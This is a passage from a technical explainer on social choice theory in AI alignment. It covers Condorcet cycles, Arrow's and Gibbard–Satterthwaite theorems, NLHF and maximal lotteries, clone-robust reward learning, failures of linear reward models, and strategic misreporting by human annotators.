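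In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty isn't specific to majority voting. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, state his theorem for two or more voters and three or more options. No rule that turns the voters' rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
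- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.
- The order of two options depends only on how the voters compare those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Voting on each pair separately satisfies independence but doesn't produce a ranking when the majority preferences form a cycle. Borda count always produces a ranking but, as already shown, violates independence. Copeland violates independence too. Suppose annotator 2 moves A above C, changing their ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C. A now beats C, which puts it ahead of B by 2 to 1 on Copeland scores. A and B were tied before, and no annotator has changed how they rank A relative to B.

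| Rule | Result for the three-annotator cycle | Condition it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A over B, B over C, C over A | Consistent ranking |
| Copeland score | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Borda count | Three-way tie | Independence |
| Mean rating | Depends on the ratings | Outside the theorem, because it needs more than rankings |

Mean ratings avoid Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences. But if a developer standardises each annotator's ratings within a prompt, the rating of C once again affects the comparison of A and B.

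### How likely is a cycle?

Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. One cycle occurs when the annotators hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, which can happen in six ways. The reverse cycle can happen in another six. If all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18. It rises to 7.5% with seven annotators and approaches 8.8% as the panel grows. Liu and colleagues instead drew at random the share of the population that holds each of the six rankings, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases.

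More responses create more chances for a cycle. To find out whether there is one, we only need to check groups of three, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

A cycle need not affect the choice of the best response, however. If all three annotators in the original example ranked a fourth response, D, above the rest, D would be the Condorcet winner and A, B and C would still form a cycle below it. If there are no ties, a missing Condorcet winner always implies a cycle, but a cycle doesn't imply a missing winner. For three annotators with random rankings, the figures are:

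| Number of responses | Average number of three-response cycles | Chance that no response beats all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 11.1% |
| 9 | 4.67 | 29.9% |

Liu and colleagues proved that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. For example, 300 responses can be split into 100 separate groups of three. If rankings are random, each group has a 1-in-18 chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that none does is only 0.3%. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls toward zero, but more slowly. With three annotators, it is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses.

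Their theorems also cover some rankings that aren't uniformly random, including those from the Luce model, which gives every response a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. Liu and colleagues assume that the weights stay between two fixed positive limits and the number of annotators stays the same while the number of responses grows.

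Under these assumptions, cycles result from using small panels. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Most of the whole population therefore prefers the response with the larger weight, so the population's majority preferences contain no cycle. If one response has twice the weight of another, two thirds of the population prefer it, but the majority of a 3-person panel prefers the other response 26% of the time, and the majority of a 25-person panel does so 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model is very unlikely to capture human preferences accurately. Their proof supports this for the votes of a fixed panel on a very large set of responses, but not for the population the panel represents.

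The assumptions also leave out any shared scale for ordering the responses. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) notes that if voters' rankings all follow from their positions on a common left–right scale, there is always a Condorcet winner. Response length could be such a scale. If each annotator has an ideal length and prefers responses closer to it, nobody ranks the middle-length response of three last. In the three-annotator cycle, each response comes last for someone, so that cycle is impossible. A developer who can rely on such a structure can drop Arrow's first condition and use majority voting safely.

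### Cycles in real data

There is little evidence about cycles in human judgments of AI responses. In 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted the lack of a curated dataset of cyclic human preferences. Researchers could count majority cycles directly in CoVal, a newer dataset for which OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank responses to value-laden prompts. It contains 1,399 sets of rankings, each covering four responses and averaging about 17 annotators.

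Elections offer a rough comparison. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Some of the polls without a winner may have had ties rather than cycles. Voters choosing councillors also differ from annotators judging several versions of an answer, so neither figure is a good estimate for preference data.

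Other published figures measure inconsistency within a single model rather than disagreement between people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), single AI judges compared long answers to questions, and their choices violated transitivity at rates from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models the same pairs many times and found inconsistencies that random noise around one ranking couldn't explain. In a set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, which resembles the voting paradox within one model.

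Gordienko and colleagues treated benchmark metrics such as accuracy and speed as voters and language models as candidates, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a test called MMLU. In formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. The benchmark covers 23 models, which form 1,771 groups of three, so finding at least one cycle in a subject doesn't show that cycles are common. A trade-off between accuracy and speed is also not evidence of how often annotators' majorities conflict.

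### Choosing at random among the responses in a cycle

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, doesn't reduce each response to one number. It estimates the vote share for each pair and treats training as a game. One player chooses a policy π and the other a policy π′. Each policy produces a response, and the first player's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer their response. The first player looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

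max over π, min over π′ of E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than half the votes. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this equilibrium matches Peter Fishburn's 1984 voting rule, the maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

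For the three-annotator cycle, the solution gives each response a probability of one third, as in rock-paper-scissors. Against this policy, A gets half the votes on average, because it ties with itself and gets two thirds against B and one third against C. B and C also average half. A policy that always chose A would get only a third of the votes against C. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) argues that the equal split is fairer, since any single choice would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large groups. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because the method produces probabilities rather than a ranking.

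In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In the seven-person example with the rankings split 3–2–2, A beats B by three votes, B beats C by three and C beats A by one. A and C therefore get 3/7 each and B gets 1/7, even though C comes last under Borda count. These probabilities also differ from the shares of first-place rankings, which are 3/7 for A and 2/7 each for B and C.

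Liu and colleagues proved that, when no pair is tied, the game's solution mixes responses only if there is no Condorcet winner. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. But a Condorcet winner gets all the probability, however small its majorities. In the original example of seven annotators, the maximal lottery always chooses A, which beat both rivals by only 4–3. In a larger set of responses, the lottery chooses only from the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside the group.

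The method also needs more computation. A reward model can score 64 responses with 64 evaluations, while a model that reads two responses at a time needs 2,016, one for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of evaluations by representing each response as a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a plane. The predicted log-odds that one response beats another are the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart at a distance of 0.89 from the centre, the model reproduces all three two-thirds majorities. On a test set built to contain cycles, this kind of model was nearly perfect, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Because the researchers constructed the cycles themselves, the test doesn't show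 how much the extra flexibility matters for ordinary preference data.

### When moving a response up lowers its probability

Maximal lotteries can violate monotonicity, the requirement that a response not lose probability when an annotator moves it up. Suppose nine annotators have these rankings:

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 3 |
| C, A, B | 2 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by three. The maximal lottery gives A and B 43% each and C 14%. If the last annotator moves A above B, A's lead over B grows to three votes, which makes all three margins equal and gives each response 33%. A's probability falls because the change weakens B, the only response that beats C, and C is the only response that beats A.

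In practice, developers add a KL penalty that keeps both players' policies close to the base model. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, write its weight as τ and show that the solution satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(m(y) / 2τ)

where m(y) is y's average majority margin, as a fraction of the annotators, against responses drawn from π itself. In the three-annotator cycle, a base model that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each leads to probabilities of 34%, 29% and 37% at τ = 0.01. With equal Bradley–Terry rewards, the policy stays at 80–10–10 however weak the penalty.

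*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML, 2026) proves that this kind of regularisation improves the formal properties of the maximal-lottery rule, but Borda count still violates key conditions. A penalty can't repair Borda count because it limits how closely the policy follows the rewards without changing the rewards.

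Adding a penalty to maximal lotteries makes the probabilities change gradually as votes change. Without the penalty, a response that beats another 4–3 gets 100% of the probability, and one changed vote gives the other response 100%. With a penalty of strength τ = 1/8 and equal base probabilities, the winner gets 64%, and one changed vote lowers its share to 36%.

Holliday and colleagues proved that when every annotator gives a complete ranking without ties, NLHF always satisfies monotonicity if τ is at least 1/8, and can violate it at any smaller value. The results reported from the original NLHF experiments used τ = 0.008. At that setting, a 4–3 vote multiplies the odds between two responses by about 7,500, compared with 1.8 at τ = 1/8. A developer who wants the guarantee must therefore accept that narrow majorities will change the model's behaviour only slightly.

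Holliday and colleagues used the human rankings in CoVal to test how often such failures occur. They looked at cases where one annotator could change a response's probability by at least one percentage point. Between 13 and 332 of the 1,399 sets of rankings met this condition, depending on the settings. About 5% of these cases violated monotonicity at τ = 0.01, and none did at τ = 0.1. In one example with equal base probabilities, moving a response up in one person's ranking lowered its probability from 73% to 53%.

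Even with regularisation, the result of NLHF can depend on the order in which a developer uses two batches of annotations, whatever the value of τ. At τ = 0.01, at least 18–21% of all CoVal rankings could be split into two batches whose order noticeably changed the result. In an extreme case, one order gave nearly all the probability to one response and the reverse order gave it to another.

DPO doesn't depend on batch order in this way and always satisfies monotonicity, but adding an annotator who ranks a response first can lower that response's probability, because the rest of the annotator's ranking changes the rewards of the other responses. In one CoVal example, the probability fell from 87% to 27%. At DPO's default setting (equivalent to β = 10), 14–20% of the cases where one annotator mattered showed either this failure or the reverse, in which adding an annotator who ranks a response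 last raises its probability.

When Holliday and colleagues trained real language models, DPO's results closely matched the theory. Those of Nash-MD, an NLHF algorithm, usually did too, but sometimes it failed to find a response that annotators strongly supported and the base model almost never produced. In those cases, it shifted probability to a response that was more likely at the start, and changing the training settings didn't fix this.

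## Do the rules keep their properties when a reward model must generalise?

If annotators judge every response, and the reward model can give each response any reward, the properties of each rule follow from its formula:

| | Borda count (pooled labels) | Copeland score (majority labels) | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | No | Yes | No |
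| Puts a Condorcet winner first | No | Yes | No |
| Robust to approximate clones | No | No | Yes |

The seven annotators provide the counterexamples for the second and third rows. Their majorities rank the responses A, B, C, but Borda count puts B first and mean rating puts C first. Mean rating satisfies Pareto optimality because a response that every annotator rates higher also has a higher average.

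An approximate clone is a response nearly identical to another in the candidate set, such as a paraphrase. Halpern and colleagues expect many approximate clones in preference data, because language models tend to produce a few basic answers in many wordings. Mean ratings are robust to these clones because each mean depends only on a response's own ratings, but rules based on comparisons don't have this property.

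Real reward models don't meet either condition the table depends on, because annotators compare only a small sample of pairs and the model has too few parameters to set every reward freely.

### A near-copy changes the winner

Suppose the developer adds A′, a near-copy of A that all seven annotators rank directly below A.

| | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points before | 8 | – | 9 | 4 |
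| Borda points after | 15 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Copeland score after | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A gains seven points from being ranked above its copy, A′, while B gains three, because only three annotators prefer B to A′. A therefore overtakes B, although no annotator has changed their ranking of A, B and C. In the Bradley–Terry fit, A's reward goes from 0.20 below B's to 0.48 above it. A near-copy of C, ranked directly below C, would instead extend B's lead over A to 15–12.

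Much of A's gain comes from a unanimous preference about a trivial difference. If annotators chose evenly between A and A′, A would gain only 3.5 points and B would stay ahead, 12 to 11.5. But with three copies of A instead of one, A would still lead, 18.5 to 18.

The Copeland order stays the same here because A was already the Condorcet winner, but it is less stable in a cycle. In the three-annotator cycle, each response had one majority win. Adding a copy of A, ranked directly below A, gives A and C a second win, while B still has one. Maximal lotteries handle exact duplicates, but Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate clone can change them, however close the copy is.

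### Giving near-copies less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, require that a sufficiently close copy receive almost the same reward as the original and leave all other rewards almost unchanged. They proved that ordinary Bradley–Terry training, with a penalty on large rewards, fails this test. Their alternative gives each response a weight w:

L = −Σ w(a) · w(b) · P(a ≻ b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(a) · r(a)²

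To calculate the weights, they treat each response as a point in space, for example with a text embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In one of their examples, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and the candidates lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives them weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last candidate at (0.9, 1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone.

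The weighted loss ranks responses by their weighted average vote share. Suppose A and its copy A′ share a third of the weight, and B and C have a third each. If annotators choose evenly between A and A′, A's weighted average is 0.55, the same as before A′ was added, and B stays first with 0.60. This holds for any number of copies.

But if all seven annotators prefer A to A′, A's weighted average rises to 0.63 and A still overtakes B. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because Procaccia and colleagues assume that annotators value similar responses almost equally and choose between them almost at random. This assumption is reasonable for paraphrases, but an answer with one wrong digit in a drug dose can be very close to the correct answer in an embedding even though annotators value the two very differently.

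Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to the request "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under ordinary training, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under weighted training, the average rewards barely changed. The researchers designed this case to show the problem and say it doesn't indicate how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

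The weights also depend on the chosen embedding, distance measure and space. In the Paris experiment, the space was a cube with as many dimensions as the embedding. Most points in such a cube don't correspond to any text, so a response may get a large weight because it borders an empty region. The results were similar with other spaces. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding when two responses count as close.

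### Which pairs do annotators compare?

The choice of pairs matters as well as the choice of responses. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) showed that Bradley–Terry-type models don't always follow the majority. Ge and colleagues note that this result relies heavily on annotators comparing some pairs more often than others.

The table below uses the seven annotators' votes to show how much the frequencies matter. The vote shares are the same in every row and C's reward is always 0, but the number of comparisons per pair differs.

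| Comparisons collected | Reward of A | Reward of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 0.82 | 1.02 | B |
| A with B four times as often as the other pairs | 0.98 | 0.85 | A |
| None of A with B | 0.29 | 1.79 | B |
| None of A with C | 2.08 | 1.79 | A |
| None of B with C | 0.29 | 0 | A |

A comes first once annotators compare it with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. A developer might unintentionally cause a similar shift by collecting extra labels where the vote is close. If both 4–3 pairs had more than three times as many labels as the 6–1 pair, A would come first.

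Missing comparisons can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose annotators compare A only with C, A′ only with B, and B also with C. The reward model can match all three vote shares exactly by placing A 0.29 above C, B 1.79 above C and A′ 0.29 above B. This puts A′ 2.08 above C and A 0.29 above C, although all seven annotators prefer A to A′. Comparing A with A′ directly would correct the order, but only if annotators did so at least about a quarter as often as they compared each other pair. A developer who avoids showing annotators near-identical responses would never collect these comparisons.

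Majority labels lead to the same mistake on these three pairs, but they are less sensitive to how often each label appears. If the majorities form no cycle, a set of rewards can agree with every label, so frequency matters little. Mean ratings are instead sensitive to who rates the prompt. Without the annotator who gave C a 10, C falls from first place to last, while A and B tie with a mean of 5.

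### Why a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

The final layer of a reward model typically computes a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that the rest of the model derives from the prompt and response:

r(y) = θ₁ · φ₁(y) + θ₂ · φ₂(y) + …

If the developer keeps the features φ fixed and trains only the weights θ, the reward is linear. Ge and colleagues call the study of aggregation under this restriction "linear social choice". *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example of the rankings it rules out. Three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. The reward rises with the feature if the weight is positive and falls if it is negative, so only two of the six strict rankings are possible and the middle response can't come first.

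Training can also reverse a unanimous preference, even when some linear reward would get it right. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* shows this with three responses that have two features each. In one version of the example, P is at (1, 0), Q at (0, 0) and R at (−0.1, 0.1). Every annotator gives the features weights of 0.5 and 1, so they value P at 0.5, R at 0.05 and Q at 0. The learned weight vector θ can point in any direction but must have length 1.

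| Weights | Loss for P over Q | Loss for P over R | Loss for R over Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own direction (0.45, 0.89) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.68 |
| Best fit (1.00, 0.06) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.34 |

The best fit gives R a reward of −0.09 and Q a reward of 0, although everyone prefers R. Because R and Q are so close together, ordering them correctly reduces the loss very little. The comparisons with P involve much larger differences, almost entirely in the first feature, so training puts almost all of the weight on that feature.

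The mistake can matter more for new responses, which are scored with the same weights, than for R and Q, which are nearly identical. The annotators would value a response at (−1, 1) as much as P, but its reward would be −0.94, far below Q's.

The example needs the limit on θ's length. Without it, training could keep lengthening θ in the annotators' own direction, which would bring all three losses close to zero. Disagreement among annotators creates a similar limit by itself, because a large margin on a disputed pair produces a high loss on the labels that contradict it.

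Ge and colleagues' proof uses this effect. Suppose that three responses lie at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), that 60% of annotators rank them in that order and that 40% rank them in reverse. The best weights are then about (0.27, 0), so the second feature has no influence. Now suppose someone makes a copy of the last response with slightly less of the first feature and twice as much more of the second. If the majority gives the features weights of 1 and 1, and the minority gives them −1 and 0, both groups prefer the copy. The reward model still ranks it lower, because it has less of the only feature that counts. The proof adds near-copies of the other two responses as well, which keeps the fitted weights almost unchanged. (Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect number in the published proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.)

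The theorem also shows that a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss in Bradley–Terry training, violates pairwise majority consistency. Majority labels restore that property whenever a linear reward can produce the majority ranking. However, Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority sometimes violates Pareto optimality. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with individual votes, also loses Pareto optimality when restricted to linear rankings.

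Mean ratings avoid the problem in the special case where each annotator's ratings are a linear function of the features. The average rating is then linear too, so a linear reward model can learn it exactly and preserves every unanimous preference. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 won't usually be linear in a language model's features, so this guarantee usually doesn't apply to them.

### Do more flexible models or better data help?

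*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can still violate Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with only three annotators. The construction needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any width, provided their parameters stay within a suitable limit. The counterexample uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and about 1.5 million for a width of 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but a more flexible model seems to be at risk only with a larger or more awkward dataset. Both proofs arrange the responses so that a simple function gives the best possible rewards, then place two responses very close together where that function contradicts a unanimous preference.

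Better-balanced data can help linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality, even for pairs that nobody compared. Each comparison corresponds to an arrow from one response to the other in the feature space. If the arrows have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators have different preferences, Pareto optimality holds for the logistic loss and many others.

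The proof relies on symmetry. When the data are spread evenly in all directions, an annotator's loss depends only on θ's length and on the angle between θ and the annotator's weights. If θ contradicts a preference that everyone shares, some other θ of the same length makes a smaller angle with every annotator's weights. That θ has a lower total loss, so the original is not the best fit.

The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference between two responses by its length before calculating the loss. In the example with P, Q and R, this is just enough to bring R back above Q. In general, though, the directions must also be balanced. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so covering all directions evenly would take an enormous number of comparisons. Reweighting existing comparisons helps only in directions the data already cover.

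Even perfectly balanced data don't guarantee pairwise majority consistency, and this property may not be desirable here. If annotators fall into two groups with different weights, it requires θ to match the larger group's weights exactly. An increase in one group's share from 49% to 51% would then switch the reward model from the other group's preferences to its own. A developer might prefer a compromise that changes gradually with the groups' shares.

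### Building the properties into training

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It works as follows:

1. Find the response with the highest Copeland score that some linear reward can put first without reversing a unanimous preference, and put it first.
2. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way.
3. Continue until every response has a place.

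The resulting ranking satisfies Pareto optimality and matches the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. It also places first any response that more than half the annotators rank first.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a corrected version of Ge and colleagues' counterexample with six responses. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, linear Bradley–Terry training violated both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency in all 30 runs, while the Copeland-based rule violated neither. More data made Bradley–Terry training worse, because it brought the fit closer to the flawed optimum. However, the Copeland-based rule mostly corrected the order of the lower-ranked responses. Both methods usually put the same response first, and the top response was equally bad for the minority under both.

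Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule returns nothing if no linear reward agrees with all the unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that every annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward, which a developer can't check without complete rankings. The rule also determines only an order, not the reward margins that the policy's behaviour depends on.

Nasipuri and colleagues avoid the first of these limits by adding an individual correction to each response's linear reward:

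r(y) = θ · φ(y) + ε(y)

Their algorithm looks for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference. If the majorities form a cycle, it drops some of them but never a unanimous preference. A solution always exists. But the corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so a new response would get its reward from θ alone. A second version of the algorithm therefore also penalises θ for each preference that θ fails to reproduce without the corrections.

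The researchers tested the algorithm on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a question. Each trial used 500 questions, and therefore 2,000 statements, each represented by 768 fixed features. The table shows how many preferences θ alone reversed:

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed | Time in seconds |
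|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 |
| With the penalty on θ | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 |

The improvement is large, but it was measured on the same preferences the algorithm used to choose θ. With four statements per question, the dataset contains only 1,500 independent reward differences, about two for each of the 768 weights. A method that searches directly for weights with few reversals can therefore fit many accidental patterns. Bradley–Terry training has the same number of weights but aims to match vote shares, so it was bound to do worse on this measure. The more important test for a reward model is whether the new method also reverses fewer preferences on new questions.

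### Would richer features solve the problem?

Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can produce any ranking of m responses if there are at least m − 1 features and the responses don't lie in a special arrangement, such as three on one line. But a preference dataset usually contains far more responses than a model has features, and the same weights must score all of them.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect prediction of every vote share, into two parts. The embedding loss arises when features fail to distinguish responses that annotators treat differently. The agreement cost arises when no single set of rewards can match the vote shares, as in a Condorcet cycle. The paper argues that richer features lower the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by revealing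 more cycles.

In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, A and C get the same reward if the features can't distinguish them. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so B appears to tie with the combined response. The excess loss is 0.057 for each comparison of two different responses, and all of it is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the best rewards are still equal and the excess loss is still 0.057, but all of it is now agreement cost.

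However, richer features in the example changed the source of the error without increasing it. More generally, if the final layer can compute any function of the features, it can ignore new ones, so adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss. In experiments with two pretrained text encoders on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Limited data or restrictions on the fitted rewards probably contributed to that pattern, along with cycles.

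### How much of this applies to large reward models?

Halpern and colleagues describe the linear model as a convenient special case, because developers often train the features together with the final layer. This weakens the counterexamples, which depend on each response's features being fixed. A network that can change its features could move R away from Q in a direction that reflects what annotators value. If the network is flexible enough to give every response in the dataset its own reward, the table at the start of this section applies to those responses, but not to new ones.

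*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* conjectures that the failures extend to deeper networks on fixed features and to transformers (the networks behind language models) of any fixed size. A proof would show that some dataset causes a violation, but not that ordinary preference data do. The experiments by Procaccia and colleagues, Rawat, and Nasipuri and colleagues all use fixed features, so they don't show whether ordinary data cause violations in a transformer that learns its own features.

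Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of annotators grows. None of the three original pairs in the seven-annotator example has a unanimous vote. Pareto optimality matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in methods where people or AI models judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A violation would then mean the reward model prefers a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

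## Can annotators gain by misreporting their preferences?

All the results so far assume that annotators report what they prefer. But an annotator who wants a particular response to win can sometimes do better by ranking its strongest rival last or by exaggerating a rating. A rule is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. Majority voting between two responses is strategyproof, but Borda count, Copeland scores and mean ratings are not when there are three or more responses.

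### From two responses to three

An annotator who prefers A to B can't gain by misreporting in a majority vote between the two, because a vote for B never helps A. The same is true of pooled labels when there is only one pair, because every vote for A increases A's reward margin. When ratings are averaged, annotators can gain by exaggerating even with one pair. In the seven-annotator example, B has a higher mean than A, 4.57 to 4.43, but any one of A's four supporters can put A ahead by rating it 10 instead of 6.

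No one can gain by misreporting their preference in a majority vote between two options, but Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this doesn't extend to three. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, accepts all possible rankings, and allows at least three different options to win. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed person's first choice always wins.

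The theorem says that under any other rule, someone could gain by lying for at least one set of rankings. It doesn't say how often this happens or how much the liar needs to know. Those things depend on the rule, as the seven annotators show:

| Rule | Honest winner | Successful misreport | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | B | Two of A's four supporters rank B last | A |
| Mean rating | C | One of A's supporters rates A, B and C as 10, 1 and 1 | A |
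| Copeland score | A | None | – |
| Median rating | A | None | – |

Under Borda count, honest reports give A 8 points, B 9 and C 4. If two annotators who rank the responses A, B, C report A, C, B instead, B loses two points and C gains two, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7 and C's 6. When annotators compare pairs, each of the two needs to give only one false answer, that C is better than B. If the base model gives the three responses equally often, this misreporting raises A's probability in the policy trained at β = 10 from 12% to 86%. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this incentive when they showed that pooled comparisons follow Borda count.

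The tactic can backfire. If all four of A's supporters rank B last, B falls to 5 points and C rises to 8, tying with A. C could then win the tie-break, although six of the seven annotators prefer B to C.

Under the mean, a single annotator can gain by misreporting. If one of A's supporters rates A, B and C at 10, 1 and 1, the means become 5.00, 4.00 and 4.43. B's two supporters could respond by giving B a 10 and the others a 1, which would put B first with 5.43. If all seven annotators gave their favourite a 10 and everything else a 1, the means would be 6.14, 3.57 and 2.29. Averaging would then only count first choices and would lose the information about how strongly people feel, which is the reason for collecting ratings.

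The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that always choose a Condorcet winner as less manipulable alternatives to Borda count. The table fits this advice, because the three annotators who want to stop A from winning already vote against it in both of its contests, so misreporting can't take any more votes from A.

An annotator can still manipulate Copeland scores if they can create a cycle. In the earlier example, three annotators reported the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which form a cycle. Suppose the first annotator's true ranking is A, C, B. An honest report would make C the Condorcet winner. Falsely placing B above C creates the cycle, so all three rewards become equal and the policy goes back to the base model. If the base model gives A 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the policy will usually give the annotator's favourite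 answer, which would have lost under honest reporting.

### Why the median resists exaggeration

Conitzer and colleagues describe three people rating one response on a scale from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the mean is 5. By reporting 0, the third person pulls the mean down to 4, closer to the 3 they consider right. The median is 6 whether they report 3 or 0.

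An annotator can move the median only by reporting a rating on the other side of it. Someone whose true rating is below the median could do this, but it would push the median up, further from what they want. Someone whose true rating equals the median already has the result they want.

Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof if annotators have single-peaked preferences about the result. Preferences are single-peaked if each annotator has one ideal final rating and likes the result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. In the example, the third person's ideal is 3, so they would rather see a 5 than a 6.

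An annotator who cares about which response wins may accept a median further from their own rating to get the winner they prefer. Suppose one of A's four supporters is a harsh rater who gives A, B and C ratings of 4, 3 and 2 instead of 6, 5 and 4. A's median falls to 4, and B wins with 5. If the harsh rater gives A a 10 instead, A's median returns to 6 and A wins. The median is now further from the 4 the annotator thinks A deserves, but their preferred response wins. Training on median ratings therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate just to bring a response's score closer to one's own rating, but annotators can still have an incentive to exaggerate to change which response wins.

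### One dishonest annotator and a reward model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies misreporting when a developer learns rewards from comparisons. In its model, each annotator values responses by a weighted sum of known features and judges a fixed list of pairs. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across all annotators. A dishonest annotator answers as though they had different weights in order to change the final policy.

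They found that two existing methods for handling diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. One maximises the annotators' average reward. Suppose response P has the features (0.5, 0.5) and response Q has (0.75, 0). One annotator cares only about the first feature and another only about the second. P has a total value of 1 and Q has 0.75, so the method chooses P, which is worth 0.5 to the first annotator. If that annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, P's total falls to 0.5. The method then chooses Q, which is worth 0.75 to them. A similar lie works against the other method, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

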